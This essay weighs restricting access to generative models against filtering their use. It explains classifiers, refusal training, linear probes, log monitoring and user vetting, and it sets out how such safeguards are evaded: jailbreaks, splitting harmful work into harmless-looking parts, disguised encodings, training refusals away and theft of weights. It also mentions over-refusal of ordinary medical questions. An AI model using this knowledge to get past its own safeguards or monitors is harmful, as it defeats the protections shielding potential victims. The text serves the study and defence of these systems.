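# Restricting access to generative models or filtering their use: which does safety depend on?

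## How developers limit misuse of generative models

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, computer code, images or other material in response to a request. A model that can help hospital staff find and fix weaknesses in their software can also help an extortionist find those weaknesses. Developers try to prevent such misuse in two ways. They can filter use by making the model available to the public but running classifiers, which are separate automated systems that flag or block harmful requests and answers. Or they can restrict access by limiting who can use the model or who can obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

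Most people use hosted models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These run on the computers of the developer or a partner company, and users access them over a network. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. Much of the disagreement about safety stems from this difference, because most safeguards run on the host's computers rather than being built into the weights.

Three kinds of harm recur in the debate: cyberattacks, biological weapons, and sexual imagery of children or of people who never agreed to it. Developers' policies don't treat them equally. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' published policies on severe risks. By its count, eleven list biological weapons as a threat, and eleven list cyberattacks or malicious software. Only Cohere's policy names child sexual exploitation.

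### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to find an unknown flaw in a web browser and write a program that exploits it. This is a dual-use request, meaning it can serve legitimate or harmful ends. Security researchers do such work to get flaws fixed, and intruders do it to break in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes in some detail the safeguards the request would encounter.

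The host checks the account first. It may have verified the user's identity or blocked connections from certain countries. OpenAI also sorts accounts by risk, and Astra refuses most dual-use security work for accounts assessed as higher risk, although it would otherwise do that work. The limits are looser for users in the company's programme for vetted security researchers, so the same request can get three different answers depending on the user's account.

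The input classifiers act next. A fast one checks only whether the conversation touches on biology, chemistry or computer security. Anything it flags goes to a slower model trained specifically to make safety decisions, which matches the exchange to a list of threats and blocks the high-risk categories. At this stage, OpenAI blocks large-scale automated searches for security flaws, among other uses, by anyone outside its vetted programme.

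OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives error rates for an earlier version of this pair, which covered only biology. The fast classifier caught 96% of the biology-related material in its test, and 74% of what it flagged was about biology. OpenAI tested the slower model on harder cases, including borderline exchanges and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that had beaten a previous version. It caught 84% of the dangerous exchanges, but about a third of those it flagged were harmless. Because these cases were hard, the slower model's error rates are probably lower in everyday use. OpenAI chose settings that let through fewer harmful requests (false negatives) but block more harmless ones (false positives).

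If earlier safeguards haven't stopped a request, the model itself may decline it. In refusal training, developers show the model examples of declined requests, then reward it for answers that human or automated raters prefer. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, this training changes the model's surface behavior but leaves its underlying abilities in place, so a good jailbreak can still draw them out. Too much refusal training also makes a model refuse ordinary medical questions. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, specialists with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get dangerous help from ChatGPT Agent. On a set of their challenging prompts, refusal training alone produced a safe answer 88% of the time. The other layers of protection are meant to catch the remaining 12%.

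Other classifiers check the answer while the model writes it. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI runs probes on the model's internal activity. If that activity suggests the model is about to produce harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it resume. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also runs classifiers on both requests and answers. These classifiers are language models trained on synthetic examples. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a broad range of biological questions go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead of being refused, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

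Some misuse is visible only across many conversations that each look harmless, so the host needs logs to detect it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) distinguishes real-time classifiers, which must be fast and use little compute, from monitors that review logs afterwards. These monitors can take longer and work better, but they cannot withdraw an answer the user already has. They also require the host to keep logs. Users of Fable 5, as thezvi noted, must agree to 30 days of data retention.

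The last step is to act on misuse found in the logs. In 2025 OpenAI had automated systems and biological-threat experts look for users to ban, took measures to stop banned users from returning under other accounts, and reserved the right to notify the police in extreme cases. Anthropic uses newly discovered jailbreaks to update its classifiers and aims to close each gap within days to weeks. How much this helps depends on the harm. OpenAI's analysts assumed that someone building a biological weapon would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, which would leave time to detect and ban them. But a model can produce a sexual image of a real person in its first response, so banning the user afterward doesn't prevent the harm to that person.

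### What remains after a download

Now suppose that the same person downloads an open-weight model of equal ability and runs it at home.

| Layer | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The host decides who gets in, and how strict the limits are | None |
| Input and output classifiers | The host runs them, and users cannot switch them off | They run only if the user installs them |
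| Refusal training | Present, and the host controls any further training | Present at first, but the user can train it away |
| Review of logs | The host can see patterns over time | The developer sees nothing |
| Banning | The host can close the account | There is no account to close, and the developer cannot recall the copy |

Refusal training is the only layer in the table that remains when someone downloads the model, and it is fragile. Frontier Model Forum cites research in which further training on a few dozen harmful examples was enough to undo it. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it, and researchers are working on durable safeguards, which are meant to survive both download and further training. Neither method uses a classifier, a separate program between the user and the model that users can leave out when they run the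 model themselves.

Classifiers work only where someone, not necessarily the developer, controls access to the model. A company that sells access to an open-weight model can filter its customers' use with its own classifiers. But a customer who dislikes them can download the same model, which is not possible with Astra or Fable 5.

Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, because whoever obtains them can use the model without any of the protections around it. Anthropic gives this as its reason for guarding its weights. Its measures include a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The files are very large, so a thief would need either a long time or a conspicuous amount of bandwidth. Eleven of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contain commitments on the security of weights. However, *AI companies have started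 saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, judged that four leading developers either did not claim to be secure against groups of hackers or made dubious claims. This was one critic's reading of public documents, but outsiders have little other evidence.

### Four things called "restricting access"

People who argue about restricting access may mean any of four policies, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

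A developer can restrict access to a model's weights while still offering the model to the general public, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with Astra and Fable 5.

A stronger measure is to vet users, giving a more permissive model only to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. In June 2026, Anthropic built two configurations on a single set of weights. It released Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, to the public, and gave Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who defend critical software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its own models with strong hacking abilities.

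A developer can also withhold a model from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software.

Finally, a host can exclude users by country. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the host compares users' locations and network addresses with lists of countries under sanctions. The aim is to keep powerful models from states that may be running illicit weapons programmes. However, users can disguise their location, and sanctions lists are a poor guide to which users are dangerous.

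These policies affect the use of classifiers in different ways. Withholding the weights makes classifiers possible. Vetting replaces some classifiers for some users. Keeping a model from the public removes the need for public-facing classifiers while the policy lasts. Excluding a country changes nothing for the remaining users.

The claim that safety depends on restricting access could mean that restriction is necessary, so that no developer could keep harm acceptably low without it. It could also mean that restriction is sufficient, so that a developer who restricted access would need little else.

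Safety that depends on classifiers requires someone to withhold the model's weights. Not every model needs this protection, since some have no dangerous abilities worth filtering and others add little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing tools, including other models, already allow. The need to withhold weights also doesn't show that users need vetting. If classifiers kept working for a long time on models open to the public without vetting, that would be evidence against the need to vet users, but it wouldn't weaken the case for withholding the weights.

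It is doubtful that any of the four policies is sufficient on its own. A hosted model without safeguards would help anyone who opened an account. Vetted users can lose control of their accounts or go beyond their approved work, and OpenAI counts both among the threats it planned for with Astra. Even withholding a model from the public offers protection only until another developer builds an equally capable one. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about technical safeguards on proprietary models, which may become obsolete if other developers train similar models without them.

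### How the dispute developed

The debate took its current form in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, so it published the weights of progressively larger versions over nine months: 124 million parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, it gave four research institutions access to larger versions under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both.

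*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse during OpenAI's delay. On the forums that the researchers monitored, discussion of misusing the model had declined by mid-May, and the participants showed little technical skill. The researchers warned that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. Meanwhile, students at two universities had replicated the model from the published description; one decided against publishing the copy, and another group released a similar model. OpenAI concluded that withholding the largest version no longer made sense, because motivated people could reproduce it anyway. The delay gave researchers time to study the model, but it is much harder to show that it prevented any harm, since so little misuse appeared after the smaller versions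 were released. Staged release can also fail outright. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that a model is a tool as well as information, so a developer can let people use it without handing over its design. In his view, the debate over GPT-2 started from the wrong question by asking which information to publish and which to conceal. An early example of structured access was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through OpenAI's interface. Shevlane's scheme combines use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, with modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Use controls are largely ineffective without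 the second set, just as the table shows that classifiers depend on the weights being withheld.

The chapter's strongest argument is against partial publication. Shevlane saw no level of partial knowledge that would allow good uses of a model but prevent harmful ones. For instance, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT but withheld the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users either could not generate text or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. The smaller versions of GPT-2 also failed to separate good uses from harmful ones, because they were worse at both. A developer can also change the rules of a hosted service later, but cannot take back a published file.

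Shevlane also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that run the models. The reply was that open release lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say in how others use it, and that giving them a say would require governments or independent bodies to set the rules of access. This answers the objection only where such bodies exist and act, because otherwise the companies set the rules.

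For several years the question was rather theoretical, because developers maintained that their models could not do much harm. A developer can call a model safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or because safeguards hold those abilities in check. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how four companies moved from the first claim to the second within a few months of 2025. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. xAI did so also in August for Grok 4, which it had released in July. In each case the main worry was biological weapons.

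Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI likewise had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help a novice, and called its decision precautionary. The AI Lab Watch post argued that the companies had never properly shown their earlier models to be harmless. It also said that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, while Google DeepMind had published almost none and xAI's account was opaque.

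By September 2026, OpenAI had for the first time placed a model, Astra, at the "Critical" level of its own cybersecurity scale. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. It then released Astra to the public with those safeguards in place, but let only a small group of testers use it for the most advanced security work.

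## The case for restricting access

The argument for limiting access, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced security work, has four premises:

1. The text of a dual-use request does not show who is asking or why.
2. No filter can catch every harmful request and answer.
3. A defender must stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one success.
4. Checks on users can supply the information that the text lacks, at an acceptable cost.

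If all four hold, a developer that only filters text must either help some attackers or refuse many honest users, and it would do better to also check who its users are. The argument applies only to dangerous abilities, so it doesn't justify demanding credentials for ordinary requests such as help with a tax return.

### What the text leaves out

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, and so might someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. Both would type the same words, so the text of the request can't distinguish them. The developer must either refuse the researcher or risk helping the attacker. Requests to find an unknown flaw in a web browser pose the same problem.

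Safety systems often try to infer context from clues in the conversation, such as a mention of a job in a hospital laboratory or questions that suggest a student revising for an exam. But the user supplies all this information and can invent it. Wybitul therefore treats the problem as separate from jailbreaks, because even a model that nobody could trick could not identify who had sent a plainly worded question. Developers could instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, but vaccine researchers would then lose it too. An attacker can also split harmful work into parts that each look harmless.

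The premise is hard to dispute for a single request. A host that keeps records learns more as an account's history grows, but only after the model has answered many of the user's questions. Credentials are also limited, because they show who someone is but not their purpose, and a certified virologist can still have bad intentions.

### What researchers have proved about filters

Two groups of computer scientists have proved that filters have limits that better engineering cannot remove, but both proofs depend on assumptions that greatly affect the conclusion.

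Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish filters that look for particular patterns, such as words on a list, from filters that judge what a text means. Their results mainly concern the second kind. One result, about computer code, uses Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property (except properties that all programs have or all lack). Malicious behavior is such a property, so a host's filter cannot correctly classify every program as malicious or not.

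The theorem describes idealized computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, it does not cover real ones. It also allows for a filter that is right about nearly all the programs people actually write. Antivirus software has the same limitation, and people still find it worth running.

Their other main result concerns a model's answers and holds for texts of limited length. It rests on three assumptions. The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible form the user requests. The user may know how to recover the original, and the filter cannot determine whether the user does. A disguised version of a forbidden text counts as forbidden if the recipient can recover the original. If a filter forbids some texts, any text it permits could be a disguised form of a forbidden one, so the filter would have to forbid that text too. A consistent filter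 must therefore permit all texts or none.

This proof sets a standard of certainty that no real filter is designed to meet. To meet it, a host would have to block a paragraph about gardening because the paragraph might, in principle, stand for something else. Real filters work with probabilities, and the proof doesn't show how often they fail. Glukhov and colleagues also left two cases unsettled. The strict result about answers does not apply to a filter that checks the request as well as the answer, although the difficulty with judging programs remains. They also did not study filters that monitor the model's internal activity, though they expected guarantees to be hard to establish there too. Both exceptions cover safeguards already in use at Anthropic and OpenAI.

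A host could avoid the problem by allowing only requests and answers from an approved list, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that hosts should treat misuse as a computer security problem, since engineers in that field often manage unsolvable problems with tools such as access controls and user monitoring.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies a weakness of most practical filters, which is that they are less capable than the models they protect. A filter has to check every request quickly and cheaply, so developers make it smaller and faster than the model. Llama Guard 4, Meta's filter, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that a filter's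 speed and low cost also limit its security, because the model can work out things that the filter cannot.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a set amount of computation that nobody can shorten, even by using many computers at once. A powerful model can therefore solve a puzzle that a much faster filter has no time to solve. Ball and colleagues use this difference to prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is a model that gives harmful answers to requests the filter cannot tell from the innocent ones. The result applies to any filter that runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is a standard but unproved assumption in cryptography.

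Their revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), also contains a result about filtering answers that applies even to filters slower than the model. The result matters only where harm is hard to judge because, as Ball and colleagues note, a filter for answers is easy to build when a reader can easily see that an answer is harmful. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics. Instructions for a weapon are easier to judge, since an expert who reads them can usually recognize what they are.

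Quanta Magazine wrote that these results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. The theorem about requests is narrower. It proves that some models defeat every fast filter, but it doesn't establish whether Claude or GPT is among them. In 2025, Ball and colleagues conceded that their constructed model might behave in a contrived way, but argued that contrived weaknesses have turned out to be real before, as in 2016, when a thief stole more than $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency system through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. Researchers have since built a practical attack, inspired by the theory, that got past the filters of several commercial chatbots.

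The 2026 version gives a better reply, which is that an outside body that cannot inspect the internals of a model needs a filter that works whatever the model is like, so one counterexample is enough to defeat it. This applies better to a regulator or cloud company that has to filter someone else's model than to OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the models they filter and can inspect them. Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to a model's internals, not that the public should lose access to the model.

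A developer could also spend as much computing power on the filter as on the model, but that would be expensive, and a filter that complex could have weaknesses of its own. So the second premise is true if it means that nobody can guarantee a perfect filter. But vetting isn't perfect either, and the proofs do not help a developer choose between vetting and filtering.

### Whether one success is enough

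The third premise is persuasive because attackers can try repeatedly. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has a better than even chance of getting at least one past it.

The usual reply is that failed attempts leave traces, and the host can act on them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) base a method on this reply in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They ask how long an attacker would need to get past the safeguards, and whether the attacker would give up first. In their example, a hypothetical developer hires a red team, a group paid to attack the system. Specialists write a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each member of the team takes to get them answered. Banning the team's accounts would slow the test down, so the developer instead adds time to the score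 whenever a ban would have occurred. A separate team measures how hard it is to get a new account past the identity checks.

The developer then combines these times with experts' estimates of how long people would persist. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count an attempt as serious if it lasts more than two weeks. If evading the safeguards takes more time than the model would save, most such people gain nothing from using it. To make attacks harder over time, the developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys them on the black market when the price falls to what a novice might pay. If the estimated risk nears a set limit, the developer repairs the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the model.

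This worked example of a method doesn't measure how well any real product performs, but it does answer the premise as stated, because one success is of little use to an attacker whose plan needs fifty. Bans also change the arithmetic. If the host closed an account at the first flag, an attacker facing the 95% classifier would need about 19 accounts for each answer obtained. But hosts cannot be that strict. If the classifier also flags 1% of harmless requests, an honest user who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Hosts therefore have to wait for a pattern, which gives the attacker more attempts.

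The reply is weakest in two situations. The first is when someone finds and shares a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful requests, so that later users skip most of the work that the red team's times were meant to measure. The second is when a single output is enough to cause the harm, such as a sexual image of a real person.

Bans also work only if the banned person cannot easily open another account. Without identity checks, a ban may delay an attacker by only the few minutes it takes to register a new email address. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives this as a reason for identity checks, because a user who loses access for attempting a jailbreak then has to pass verification again before making another attempt. The strongest reply to the third premise therefore relies on a mild form of access restriction.

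### Counting the errors

Whether vetting is worthwhile depends partly on how rare attackers are. Suppose, for illustration, that a model receives 1,000,000 security requests, each from a different person, that 100 of them are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 10,094 requests, of which only 95 are malicious. More than 99% of the people it stops have done nothing wrong, because the 1% of harmless requests it flags far outnumber the malicious ones.

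Suppose the developer drops the classifier and instead vets everyone, admitting 90% of legitimate users and 5% of attackers. That admits 899,910 legitimate users and five attackers. The malicious share of requests falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 180,000, an 18-fold reduction. But vetting shuts out 99,990 legitimate users, who may lack the right documents or give up on the forms.

On these figures, vetting everyone is worse than using the classifier, because each policy lets five malicious requests through but vetting turns away ten times as many honest people. However, the comparison favors the classifier by assuming that each person makes only one request. In practice, an attacker can rephrase a blocked request in seconds but has to find another identity after failing an identity check.

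A developer can also combine vetting and filtering by asking for credentials only when the classifier flags a request. The table below applies the same vetting rates to the flagged requests. Its last row uses a broader classifier, which catches 99% of malicious requests and flags 5% of harmless ones.

| Policy | People who must show credentials | Malicious requests answered | Legitimate requests refused |
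|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0 | 5 | 9,999 |
| Vetting everyone | 1,000,000 | 5 | 99,990 |
| Classifier, then credentials if flagged | 10,094 | about 10 | about 1,000 |
| Broader classifier, then credentials if flagged | 50,094 | about 6 | about 5,000 |

The broader classifier would refuse almost 50,000 legitimate requests if it were used without credentials. Adding credentials means that it refuses half as many legitimate requests as the original classifier does alone, while answering about one more malicious request. This is the best case for the fourth premise, that credentials let a developer be more suspicious of requests without refusing more honest people. The calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, but an organized group that can get past a good classifier may also be better than most at obtaining a verified account.

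### Matching credentials to risk

Wybitul's framework is a detailed version of the combined policy. Experts in a field sort its sensitive knowledge into categories by risk, then choose a check that users must pass for each category. As the model writes an answer, the system works out whether the answer belongs to a restricted category and whether the user holds the right credential.

In Wybitul's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The one-time identity check would cost less than two dollars per user and is mainly meant to deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. For the high-risk category, Wybitul would use certificates that governments already issue to people who handle dangerous pathogens. An earlier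 version of the paper suggested starting more simply, with no check for most material and, for high-risk topics, an institutional email address plus confirmation from someone authorized to speak for the institution.

How the system handles a request can vary with its confidence. If an answer clearly belongs to a restricted category, the system refuses and shows the user which credential is missing. In borderline cases, it may let the model write the answer but keep fuller logs and run a further safety review before the user sees it.

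Sorting the knowledge is probably the hardest step. Existing rules tend to classify whole organisms or compounds, while a model gives out smaller pieces of information, such as how to grow a microbe or operate a piece of equipment. Experts would have to judge how often each piece is used for harmless and harmful purposes. Wybitul finds some encouragement in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list the precursors of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves. But some harmful projects may rely entirely on knowledge that ordinary science needs, and no category would separate those projects from legitimate work.

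For requests that a developer already refuses, Wybitul argues that offering verification gives honest users an option they did not have, and that safety need not suffer if the checks are strict enough. Strictness matters because a few attackers pass the check. In the table, adding credentials to the original classifier roughly doubles the number of malicious requests answered for this reason.

Verification adds a burden to requests that the model answers today. The case for caution is strong in pathogen biology, where Götting and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models had more tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out, than 94% of expert virologists. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, Anthropic's classifiers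 wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries in an earlier test.

This average doesn't show how unevenly the burden would fall. Most users would never notice the rule, but microbiologists, nurses and biology students would run into it constantly. The figure also doesn't apply to cybersecurity, because programming is one of the most common uses of these models and an equally crude rule for software would affect far more people.

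The system has two further drawbacks that the percentages do not measure. It links people's real names to their questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. It may also exclude competent researchers in countries that do not issue the required certificates. Wybitul suggests privacy-preserving logs for the first problem and manual approval for the second, but manual approval brings back some of the delay and discretion that standard certificates would avoid.

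### Borrowing from banks and gene synthesis

A developer can learn little from a credential about what someone plans to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind thinks a fuller access review could work. The developer first decides which uses justify access to a dangerous ability. Applicants then submit a statement of intended use, much as scientists at many universities submit protocols for dual-use research to a review board. The developer verifies applicants' identities, checks their names against lists of known or suspected terrorists, and may look through their past queries.

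Review continues after a user is admitted, because a stated purpose is only useful if someone checks it against what the user does. Shah and colleagues take several warning signs from finance, including connections from high-risk countries, a sudden rise in activity and a new account owner. They would also penalize attempts to evade monitoring. Banks in the United States must report transactions above 10,000 dollars in a day, and when customers began splitting their payments to stay under that limit, lawmakers made the splitting a crime.

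The identity checks follow the "know your customer" rules that governments impose on banks to combat money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Under American law, a bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. Banks check riskier customers more closely, which may include finding out who really owns a company and searching the news for links to crime. Companies that make DNA to order offer a second precedent. Most leading providers compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences, and staff review near matches. US guidance also recommends verifying that the customer is "a legitimate member of the scientific community".

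Gene synthesis companies are the closer parallel, since they screen both the order and the customer. But their task is easier than an AI developer's. Software can compare the specific sequence in a DNA order with a list, whereas a request to a model can take any wording. The DNA must also be shipped to an address, while a model's user can copy the answer as soon as it appears. Banks can rely on laws that bind their competitors too, but a single AI developer that demands identity documents may lose some of its customers to a rival.

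Hendrycks and colleagues want know-your-customer checks for a different reason. They think filters and refusal training are fairly robust when developers combine them, but worry that these safeguards will hamper science. They propose keeping the safeguards on for new anonymous accounts, giving verified virologists access to dual-use abilities, and removing the safeguards for enterprise customers. The last step is the riskiest, because an enterprise account may cover thousands of employees whom the developer has never checked, and a thief who takes over one of their logins would face no filter.

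### Restricting the request or the whole model

Most of these proposals keep classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues retain them for unverified users, as one layer among several. In Wybitul's framework, the system has to detect that an answer is restricted before it can require a credential. Wybitul considers two ways to do this without an ordinary classifier. Developers could train a separate model for each level of access, but they might then have to maintain dozens of models. Or they could confine the restricted knowledge to small modules inside one model, so that any use of it would visibly activate a module, but this is untested. The practical option is a classifier like those in use today, with the gap in ability that Ball and colleagues exploit in their proof. If the classifier misses a malicious request, the system won't require a credential.

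Shah and colleagues describe a similar choice. A developer can offer the full model widely and check permissions only when someone tries to use a dangerous ability, which gives more people access but depends on detecting the attempt. Or it can give vetted users a separate, secured version and everyone else a version without the ability. The second option removes the need to detect each dangerous request, but it works only if the developer can remove the ability, and the methods for doing so are at an early stage.

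A third possibility is to restrict the most capable models as a whole. Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Models for learning would have limited abilities and be open to everyone, including anonymous users. Models for research and development would require registration and identity checks, which would become stricter as the models become more capable. Frontier models would be available only to vetted organizations for approved purposes, with full logging, and nobody could download their weights. Each model would go into the highest tier that its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field or its intended use calls for, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

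Regulators or independent institutes would run the tiers. Shevlane thought structured access needed such outside bodies if it was to give the public a say in the rules. Toh and Jain prefer independent institutes because developers classify their own models quickly but without verification, while legal thresholds are rather coarse and slow to change. They think tiers are useful because someone can still monitor a model, repair it or withdraw access after release, but they do not claim that tiers would eliminate misuse.

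The drawback is that the top tier covers every use of a model, including harmless ones. Astra and Fable 5 would probably belong there, since Toh and Jain reserve it for systems with advanced reasoning, coding or planning abilities whose misuse could have serious consequences. People who now use those models for homework or office work would have to use weaker ones. Wybitul's framework would leave nearly all of that work unrestricted, but it would depend on a classifier to detect the exceptions.

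## The case for wide release behind classifiers

Most requests to powerful models are harmless, so supporters of wide release want to block the dangerous uses and let everyone have the rest. Developers can't tell from a request who sent it, but under this approach they don't need to, because they block dangerous dual-use requests from everyone. Specialists lose some legitimate uses as a result, while the general public loses little.

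The argument is most persuasive when a weaker model answers the blocked requests, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for Fable 5 at its launch. Anthropic rerouted requests about computer security and most requests about biology and chemistry in this way. If the classifiers work, an attacker who asks Fable 5 for an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) gets only what Opus 4.8 would have provided. The release then adds almost no risk in those fields, however dangerous the underlying model is. This holds only if the classifiers keep working while people try to get past them, and the result is safe only if Opus 4.8 is safe enough on its own.

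### How Anthropic builds a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind Anthropic's classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They designed it to stop universal jailbreaks because only a universal jailbreak would reliably give a novice the help needed to make a chemical or biological weapon. Novices can't check scientific claims, so they need reliably correct answers. They also need help with nearly every step, in much more detail than general knowledge provides.

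The process starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that lists what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and producing them in larger quantities. The permitted ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted categories essential for keeping the classifier from blocking too much.

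Next, a language model not trained to refuse writes questions across all the categories, with harmful and harmless answers to each. The researchers use software to translate and paraphrase these examples and to combine some of them with known jailbreaks, and they use another model to generate new attacks. They also add harmless material from contractors to reduce false positives. Because the examples are synthetic, the developer doesn't have to wait until someone tries to build a weapon, and can respond to a new threat by writing new rules and generating new examples.

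The researchers use this material to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. In training, the researchers compare each estimate with a single label for the whole answer.

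The system can't take back text the user has already seen, so one version of the training uses the highest estimate so far instead of the latest one. If the estimates after three tokens were 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the running score would be 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would stop the answer at the second token.

### Cheaper probes and a second check

This first system increased the computing power needed to run the model by almost a quarter. It also checked requests and answers separately, although some answers look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Attackers found it harder to beat, but it needed about 50% more computing power than the original pair.

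To save compute, the researchers split the work into two stages, as OpenAI does. A classifier that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one that uses more. Because a flag at the first stage leads to another check instead of a refusal, the first classifier can have a very low threshold for flagging without annoying users. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

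They then replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, which needs even less computation. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results, and a high total suggests that the exchange is harmful. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For one open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

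Training the probe is harder than running it because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless sentence and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% estimate of harm for that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the points where the probe's score for harm is highest. This penalizes the probe only slightly for treating the shared opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. They also average the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a block.

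In the finished system, which they tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Screening with a probe needs about one-fortieth of the computing power of the single exchange classifier, which makes it practical for a host to check all the traffic on a popular service. The theorem by Ball and colleagues about filtering requests doesn't apply to probes, because it covers only filters that can't see inside the model. How secure probes are in practice remains an open question.

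### One model in two forms

In April 2026, Anthropic considered its Mythos models too dangerous for general release. Axios reported that in testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in Windows. Less than three months later, the public could use a model of the same class.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights and cost the same to use. According to the security news site SC Media, Fable 5 uses a two-stage design much like the one Cunningham and colleagues developed, with a check of the model's internal activity followed by a classifier.

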